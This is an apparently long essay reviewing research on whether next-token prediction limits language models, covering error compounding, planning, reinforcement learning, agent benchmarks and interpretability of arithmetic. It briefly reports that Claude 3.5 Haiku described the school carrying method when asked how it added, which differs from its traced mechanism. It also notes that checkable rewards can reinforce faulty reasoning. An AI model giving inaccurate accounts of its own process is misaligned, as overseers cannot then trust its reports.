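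Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite other researchers' finding that only about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. A model's loss on those tokens correlates strongly with its task performance (−0.96), while its loss on the other 91 per cent shows almost no relationship to it.

Even at one token in 10,000, a training run of ten trillion tokens contains a billion examples of the calculation. Once a model has learned nearly everything it can about grammar and common phrases, learning the calculation is one of the few remaining ways to lower its loss. This is the best argument for expecting larger models and longer training to produce skills that small models lack, though it holds only if the skill can be learned from the text.

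### When errors compound

A model might predict individual tokens well and still fail at long answers, because each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares this with a self-driving car that learned by copying good drivers and slowly drifts off the road. Those drivers stayed in their lane, so the car had few examples of how to return to it.

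Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, turned this worry into a general objection. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he told his audience that language models "cannot be made factual". His argument gives each token a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

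(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole answer fail, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for 100 tokens, and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent only raises the length at which half the answers fail from 69 tokens to 693.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. The formula also requires a clear fact about which tokens are wrong, and an essay, unlike a sum, mostly lacks one.

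The ability to correct mistakes matters most. Miranda suggests modelling the text as either on track or off it, with some chance of recovery at every step. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of knocking the text off track and, once it is off, each further token has a 20 per cent chance of bringing it back. The probability that the text is on track then settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, and is the same at token 1,000 as at token 100. Mistakes still happen, but they do no harm if the model corrects them in its chain of thought before it answers, or if a program such as a proof checker rejects the faulty step. If neither the model nor any outside check can recognise the mistake, the recovery rate is zero and LeCun's formula applies again. Miranda proposes measuring which of the two curves real systems follow, but has no results yet.

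*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how errors build up. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

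The models' error rate also rose as they went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. The training objective may explain this, because human text that is full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had described the same problem in chess, where ChatGPT would write that a queen had been captured when it had not, then continue as if it had.

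With a chain of thought, planted errors no longer made the models worse, and the models could do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions without one, while R1, the version trained to reason in text first, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model available to Sinha and colleagues in September 2025, managed over 2,100. If errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 3,000 steps.

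Voting can bring the rate down much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to list all the moves themselves had broken down after five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move, and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

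1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, giving the whole run a 34 per cent chance of having no errors. A lead of four raises that chance to 99 per cent. Without voting, it would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. The system finished more than a million steps with no errors, using fairly small models.

The researchers had defined the steps in advance, so the experiment tested only the ability to carry out a plan, not to find one. Voting also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Arbuzov and colleagues note that a model's sampled answers tend to differ when it makes a reasoning error and to agree when it lacks a fact, so voting can correct reasoning errors but can't supply missing knowledge.

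Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the uniform error rate. They divide tokens into a "key" group with a high error rate and the rest, with a very low one. If 90 tokens in 1,000 have an error rate of 1 per cent and the others 0.01 per cent, the probability that the whole text is correct is 0.99⁹⁰ × 0.9999⁹¹⁰, or about 0.37. LeCun's formula, with a 1 per cent error rate for every token, gives 0.00004. But if key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text as it grows, the decay is slower but still exponential. It can stop being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it.

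Some theorists still expect a hard limit. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue from the rates at which models improve with size that bringing them up to the standards of scientific inquiry is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Majumdar finds that generating an answer token by token lowers the maximum reliability, by an amount that depends on how strongly the answer's tokens depend on each other. Both arguments concern what a network can do alone, so they don't rule out building a reliable system from an unreliable network and a good checker, at least for work that can be checked.

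### A shortcut that training rewards

In his argument, LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and goes wrong only when it generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple task on which next-token training does not teach the model to predict the next token well.

The task is to find a path through a network of numbered points. Several arms run outward from a central start, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. Take a case with three arms:

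- 7 → 31 → 4 → 88
- 7 → 52 → 19 → 60
- 7 → 26 → 73 → 45

The model receives all these links in a jumbled order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 60. It has to write "7, 52, 19, 60". Working forward from 7, it would have to explore every arm. The easy way is to trace the links back from 60 to 19, 52 and 7, then reverse that list.

In training, however, the model's input always includes the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a practice called teacher forcing. When it has to predict 19, it already has "7, 52" and can look for the link that begins with 52. It can get 60 from 19 in the same way. These look-ups are easy to learn and reduce the loss on those tokens to almost nothing, so the model then learns almost nothing more from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

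The trick fails only on the first choice, 52, because three links begin with 7. To get it right, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal before writing anything. Training now signals only whether that one token was right and doesn't reward tracing part of the path. If the network had ten possible operations at each of five steps, it would have to find the one correct sequence among 100,000.

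Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 puzzles in which one of several arms leads to a goal. The models learned to fit the training data perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which gives 20 per cent accuracy with five arms. When the researchers put a model on a randomly chosen arm, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there.

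Two changes to the training confirmed this explanation. When the models had to write the path backward, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch could learn the task. When the researchers replaced the earlier steps of the correct answer with blank tokens, so that the models couldn't use the shortcut, some models solved the easier puzzles, but most could not learn the harder ones.

Voting can't help here, because the model has no preference for the right arm. Checking would help, since anyone can see whether a path ends at 60, and a model guessing among five arms will succeed after five attempts on average. But this is trial and error, not planning, and it soon becomes hopeless if a task contains many such choices in a row. It is better to let the model write the backward path in its chain of thought before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan recognise that their task omits this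 working. Much published text also omits the working and gives only the result.

They suspect that stories have the same problem, though they have not tested this. A novelist may choose the backstory before writing the conflict it explains, but a model that sees the correct preceding text during training can learn to continue each part plausibly without learning to plan the whole. Sutskever's example doesn't cover this kind of planning. Predicting the murderer's name on the last page rewards a model for solving the crime, but teacher forcing may help it much less in learning to plant the first clue, which requires knowing the murderer 300 pages earlier.

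*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a counter-example to the view that next-token training is enough to learn anything. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the task with compounding errors, because a model that has never learned the crucial early token will get it wrong in use, and every later token will build on the mistake.

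One counter-example refutes "anything", but it doesn't show how common the problem is. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a reason to expect some planning from ordinary training. When a model predicts later tokens, it can use its computations at earlier ones, so training adjusts those earlier computations to help with later predictions as well as the next one. For instance, a model can predict the next move in a chess game more easily if it considers where the game is going.

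### Whether imitation stops at the human level

AGI Friday's 2026 newsletter *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* disputes the common view that prediction teaches real skills but that these level off near the human level because humans wrote the text. It uses a variant of the medical example. Doctors record cases of a new disease that none of them understands, in which bat farmers arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. A model that worked out how the disease progresses would predict the records better than one that knew only what the doctors knew.

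Prediction loss can fall below the human level, and small models surpassed people at next-token prediction years ago. But the claim that models level off at human ability is usually about what they can do for users, and a base model is at a disadvantage there because it is trained to continue a text as its writer would have, mistakes included. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a careless character without being careless herself, but a user who wants correct answers still gets the character's mistakes.

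A pure imitator can outperform the people it imitates by always picking the most probable answer. Suppose 40 per cent of writers answer a question correctly and the rest divide evenly among six different wrong answers. A perfect imitator gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.1. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right as often as the writers, but if it always picks the most probable answer, it is right every time. This works only because the writers' mistakes differ. If most of them made the same mistake, the imitator would repeat it every time. In both cases, the model learns only what some writers already knew.

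Sutskever argued in 2023 that a good enough model, asked what a person of exceptional insight would say, might extrapolate from ordinary people to someone who never existed. This requires the model to generalise well beyond its data. In November 2025, he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalise far worse than people.

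The examples people cite against a ceiling seldom isolate the effect of imitation. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* points to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself. This shows that machine learning can pass the human level, but it doesn't test whether imitation can, because the program had no human games to learn from. The page also says that the result doesn't prove language models will do the same in science. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown told LeCun that he saw no sign of progress levelling off, and cited Olympiad mathematics problems that models had solved without having seen them in training. AGI Friday reports that an old Llama model, asked how many faces each half of a cube has after a cut, said three, and that current models get it right (the answer is six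 if the cut runs parallel to a face). But current models have had much more than next-token training, and neither the Olympiad results nor the cube question shows which part of the training made the difference.

For this reason, it has become hard to find out how capable imitation alone could make a model. In a 2024 review of Yudkowsky's post, one reader called the question "academic" because developers were already adding synthetic data and human feedback to training. They have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct result whether or not a person would have written it.

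## What further training and tools add to performance on human tasks

The second premise of the performance argument is that post-training and scaffolding let a model use what it learned from prediction to complete tasks. A base model can do only a fixed amount of computation before each token, a limit that chain of thought helps overcome. It is also trained to produce the most likely human text even when that text is wrong, a problem that reinforcement learning reduces.

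### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer updates every token's list of numbers at the same time. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one therefore has to proceed from layer to layer. A longer question increases the parallel work within each layer without adding layers.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 4, and finally 1 and 2. The ball goes to position 3, stays there, and then moves to 4, 1 and 2. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can easily look up the next position from the last one and the next swap. A model that has to answer at once must combine all five swaps inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which would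 take ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much more a transformer can solve when it may write tokens before answering. It starts from an earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. If so, tracking cups through a list of swaps is outside TC⁰, and any transformer that answers immediately will fail on some lists that are too long for it, however well it is trained.

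| Tokens written first, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the length of the text. The proof uses the text as the machine's memory. Each new token records one step, and attention finds whatever the machine last wrote at its current location. So repeatedly picking a token and reading it back, the process that makes a model look like autocomplete, also makes long calculations possible.

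These theorems assume an idealised form of attention and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The 2024 post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* concludes only that nobody can rule out general reasoning from the architecture alone. Trained models do benefit in practice, as the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites experiments in which even worked examples with incorrect steps improved the answers, so working can be useful without accurately recording how the model reached its answer.

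### Training on whether the answer is right

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a checking program scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common method, then subtracts the average score for that group of attempts from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to make every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those numbers. The training doesn't include worked solutions, so it can reinforce any method that gets the answer.

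In the earlier example of a popular mistake, next-token training pulls the model towards giving the truth a probability of only 0.3. Training with a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for anything else changes the target. The average reward equals the probability of giving the truth, so raising that probability from 0.3 to 0.99 raises the average reward by the same amount. This training therefore favours the true answer, even though most writers did not give it.

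This further training rewards the model for passing a check, which is slightly different from being right, because faulty reasoning that happens to end in the correct answer earns the full reward. Some developers also penalise the model for drifting far from its original probabilities, which preserves some of the influence of human text.

The method also depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has at least one success in 57 per cent of groups of eight. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.08 per cent.

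### New ability, or ability drawn out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve anything new. They compared models before and after this training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt measures how reliable a model is, while hundreds give a better idea of what it can solve at all, because a solution with a 1 per cent chance on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of turning up at least once in 256 attempts.

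For Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 821 competition-style mathematics problems kept out of its training, the results were:

| Reinforcement learning steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on the first attempt but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and on programming and visual problems. With repeated sampling, the base model correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The trained model correctly answered 19, all of which the base model had also answered correctly.

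A base model might reach some of those answers by luck. To check, the researchers read the written steps for the hardest questions each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for nearly all of them. Their standard was generous in places. One solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, which is 100 too low, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805, also 100 too low. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct. Luck is a weaker explanation for the programming results, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

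Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to the huge number of token strings a language model could write. Nearly all of them are nonsense, so the model earns rewards only for answers close to what it would already write, and training makes those answers more likely. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than the base model for any number of attempts.

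If they are right, the second premise survives in a limited form, which says only that later training turns existing abilities into finished work. A user who gets one answer still benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 10 to 28 per cent. But all the abilities would then have to come from prediction, and further reinforcement learning could not teach a model to do anything its base model couldn't already do occasionally.

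In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a case where training went past that limit. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language whose rules replace a symbol with a string, such as b with dff, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a single target symbol. Each attempt could use 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16.

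The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they could also see that the model did this by merging rules. For example, given one rule that turns ae into c and another that turns bc into a, it would rewrite bae as a in a single step.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on its own successful attempts, which is ordinary next-token training on better data. The model improved faster at first and then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, and this training teaches the model to repeat it, whereas GRPO makes a step less probable if it occurs more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. When they repeated the main experiment on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four rising levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each circuit. Before this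 training, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

The token limit matters a great deal here, because the base model already had the individual rules and reinforcement learning added shorter methods. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve at any length. Pretraining also mattered, since the model never reliably found the shortcuts when its pretraining data seldom showed one reduction directly following another.

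Other experiments on combining skills give mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training on the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unfamiliar arrangements of the sums. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem required both, and accuracy on problems requiring a new strategy remained near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended models' ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if fine-tuning had first included some two-part examples.

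Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on steps it can already solve gives it new abilities that combine those steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and even 1,024 attempts would give it only a 0.1 per cent chance, so in practice it can't solve the problem even though it can do every step some of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it solves the problem 36 per cent of the time.

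The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved, but describes an emerging view that reinforcement learning sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the limit of its competence. This fits the arithmetic of the groups of eight, since a model almost never solves a problem far beyond that limit and so has almost no successes to learn from. It also fits a theoretical result cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that in many cases the method works only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of producing good solutions. It is hard to infer from experiments this small how far much longer training can extend the competence of the largest models, including those that proved open mathematical problems in 2026.

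### What the surrounding software adds

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, put the structure of an agent in an equation, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is their word for scaffolding, and much of what it does makes up for particular weaknesses of the network. An interpreter does exactly the arithmetic that a model does with occasional slips, and a search engine finds facts that are missing from the weights or have changed since training. Notes saved in files preserve information that no longer fits in the model's input.

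Verification and parallel attempts help most when combined. With 256 attempts and a perfect checker, the untrained Qwen model would correctly answer 69 per cent of the problems in Yue's test, against 28 per cent for a single attempt by the trained model. This takes 256 times as much computation per problem, and the checker has to be very good. If a model is right once in 100 attempts, and its checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones, then 10,000 attempts will produce 100 right answers that pass and 99 wrong ones that also pass. Nearly half of the answers the user receives are then wrong.

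If a search engine finds the fact, an interpreter does the sum and a checker removes the errors, it seems at least partly right to credit the whole system for the result rather than the language model. In the Towers of Hanoi run of more than a million moves, for example, people had broken up the task in advance. A developer can also use the model only to translate a planning problem into the format of a conventional planning program, which then does the planning.

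Early agents showed that software around a weak model doesn't achieve much by itself. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that many people in 2023 expected AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which ran a model in a loop with tools, to produce effective agents, but the results a year later were underwhelming. It also describes a researcher who got very good results on the ARC visual puzzles by giving GPT-4o a Python interpreter, when language models alone did badly on them. Experiments can separate the contributions of the model and the software by varying each while keeping the other fixed.

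People also need tools. The post's example is seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, a game with simple rules that hardly anyone could play in their head. We usually still consider an accountant competent if she uses a spreadsheet, but we expect her to choose the right formula and notice an absurd total. By that standard, a model deserves more credit when it chooses the tool, writes the query and fixes what fails than when engineers have set all of this up beforehand.

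Which component deserves credit for a result matters for claims about the model's own competence, but much less for the claim that a machine without understanding cannot do a professional's work. A client who receives a good design benefits from it regardless of which component produced it.

### Paid projects and research tasks

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests that claim about work fairly directly. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work at least as good. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3 per cent for that model on a high effort setting, and about 21 per cent for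 both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An agent that fails on nearly three projects in five can't replace a freelancer outright, but its success on the rest is evidence against the inference that a system that only predicts tokens can't do professional work at all. The index's evaluators judge only the finished product, not how the agent produced it or how fluently it talks about the project. The index covers work that a client can hand over as a brief, which leaves out much of what employees do.

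OpenAI has measured its agents on its own staff's work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

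These percentages depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Even if the agents don't change, the rate rises when researchers stop delegating hopeless tasks and falls when they delegate more ambitious ones. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that in OpenAI's report on its agents, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Where people intervened, they deserve part of the credit, which is a bigger problem for the performance argument than an agent's use of a calculator.

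### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards and picking the best of many attempts both require a way to check answers. Their gains should therefore be largest in mathematics and programming, and smaller in work where success is a matter of judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

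Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is an experiment they ran with others, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for running experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

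The agents failed even though they had feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and received many of the criticisms that human reviewers later made. They responded by adding caveats to their findings and never fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, although each had spent less than half of its model budget by the end. In this case, the AI reviewers could recognise poor work, but the agents could not use the reviews to improve their research.

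The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one harness is unlikely to have caused them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). For tasks where software can check success, the length of task that models could complete was still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

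None of this shows that the gap is growing, which would require measurements of open-ended work at several dates. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) says that people who make this argument confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. He estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check but is improving rapidly on them too, including on a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly.

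The Remote Labor Index gives Todd some support, since scores rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months on work that people, not programs, had to judge. OpenAI's figures also fit poorly with a simple division between these two kinds of work, because its agents usually failed at inference code even though engineers can test and time it. But a freelance brief states what the client wants, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat that experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

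## How models' internal methods differ from people's

The third premise of the performance argument is that a system can match people without using their methods. Testing this requires looking inside the models and deciding what would count as the same method, since two systems can be alike in one respect and differ in another.

### What counts as a different method

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing anything that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the material that carries out the procedure. A pocket calculator, a child with a pencil and a shopkeeper with an abacus all solve the same problem when they add 36 and 59. The child and the shopkeeper also follow much the same procedure, carrying from the ones to the tens, but the child uses pencil marks and the shopkeeper uses beads. The calculator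 works in binary, so both its procedure and its material differ from theirs.

A language model that reasons "in a non-human way" could differ from people in what it is made of, the problem it solves, or the procedure it uses. Everyone agrees that the material differs, and a test gives people and machines the same problem. The autocomplete dispute is about the procedure, meaning the steps between the question and the answer. Whether those steps count as human-like depends on how finely one describes them. Described broadly, both school addition and the methods researchers have found in language models work out parts of the answer and combine them. A more specific step, such as carrying a 1, is much harder to find in the models.

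### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is the best-studied case, partly because the human method is well known. To add 36 and 59, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, reaches an answer without writing out any steps. They trained a more readable network to reproduce much of the model's internal calculation. Its 30 million units, called features, often switch on for something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, then tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

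For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" through a memorised table entry, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together the paths favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The graph shows no carried 1. The rough estimate is enough to select the right tens digit, provided that it is less than 5 away from the true sum.

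People also estimate and memorise the sums of single digits. The model's method is unfamiliar because it gets the tens digit from an estimate that runs in parallel with the exact calculation of the ones digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the words "carried the 1". According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which is not how it learned to add. Asking a model about its method is therefore a poor way to find out what the method is, since the answer may accurately describe how people do the task instead.

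Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small part of what the model computes. Their examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how often the model uses them.

### A helix and a bag of rules

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three older models represent numbers. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. In each model, the internal lists of values that represent successive numbers trace out a kind of helix. Distance along the helix corresponds to a number's size, and position around it is described by four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats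 every 10, 6, 16 and 36 share one position, so position on that circle gives the last digit. Position on the circle that repeats every 2 shows whether a number is odd or even.

A model that stores numbers this way can add them by rotation. On the circle of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, since people do something similar when they work out that four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

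They tested the idea by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal list for that number with the one their formula predicts for the right number. On their measure of how far this moves the output back towards the right answer, the formula scored 7.21, against 8.34 for the model's own list for the right number, so the helix holds most of the information that the model uses. The rotation is a well-supported description of what goes into and comes out of the step that turns two helices into one, but they could not isolate the step itself. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

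In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons, or individual computing units, of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They found that most of the neurons important for arithmetic each follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond because the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the probability of answers that fit its rule, and together these small increases make 158 the model's answer. About 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each relevant layer are enough to do arithmetic, and the researchers could assign a recognisable rule to 91 per cent of them.

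When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or pure memory. The model got sums wrong because the rules that applied gave the right answer too little support, not because too few rules applied, as the researchers had expected. Slightly more rules applied to these sums than to the ones it got right.

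The helix and the bag of rules may be two descriptions of much the same mechanism, because rules that look unrelated can be parts of one procedure. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but looks like part of the circle of 10 when examined with its neighbours. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this kind of grouping in Llama-3.1-8B. They isolated 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of one layer, which fall into separate clusters that each compute the sum on a circle of a particular size. However, Nikankin and colleagues say that these periodic patterns explain only part of what they found, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several.

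### Which of these methods is general

A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 can't be used to find 100 + 1. School addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. The models' methods are more general than the table but less general than school addition. They work well in new contexts, but much less well on longer numbers.

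Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 + 9" feature is active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where a measurement that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so predicting the year of volume 36 means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

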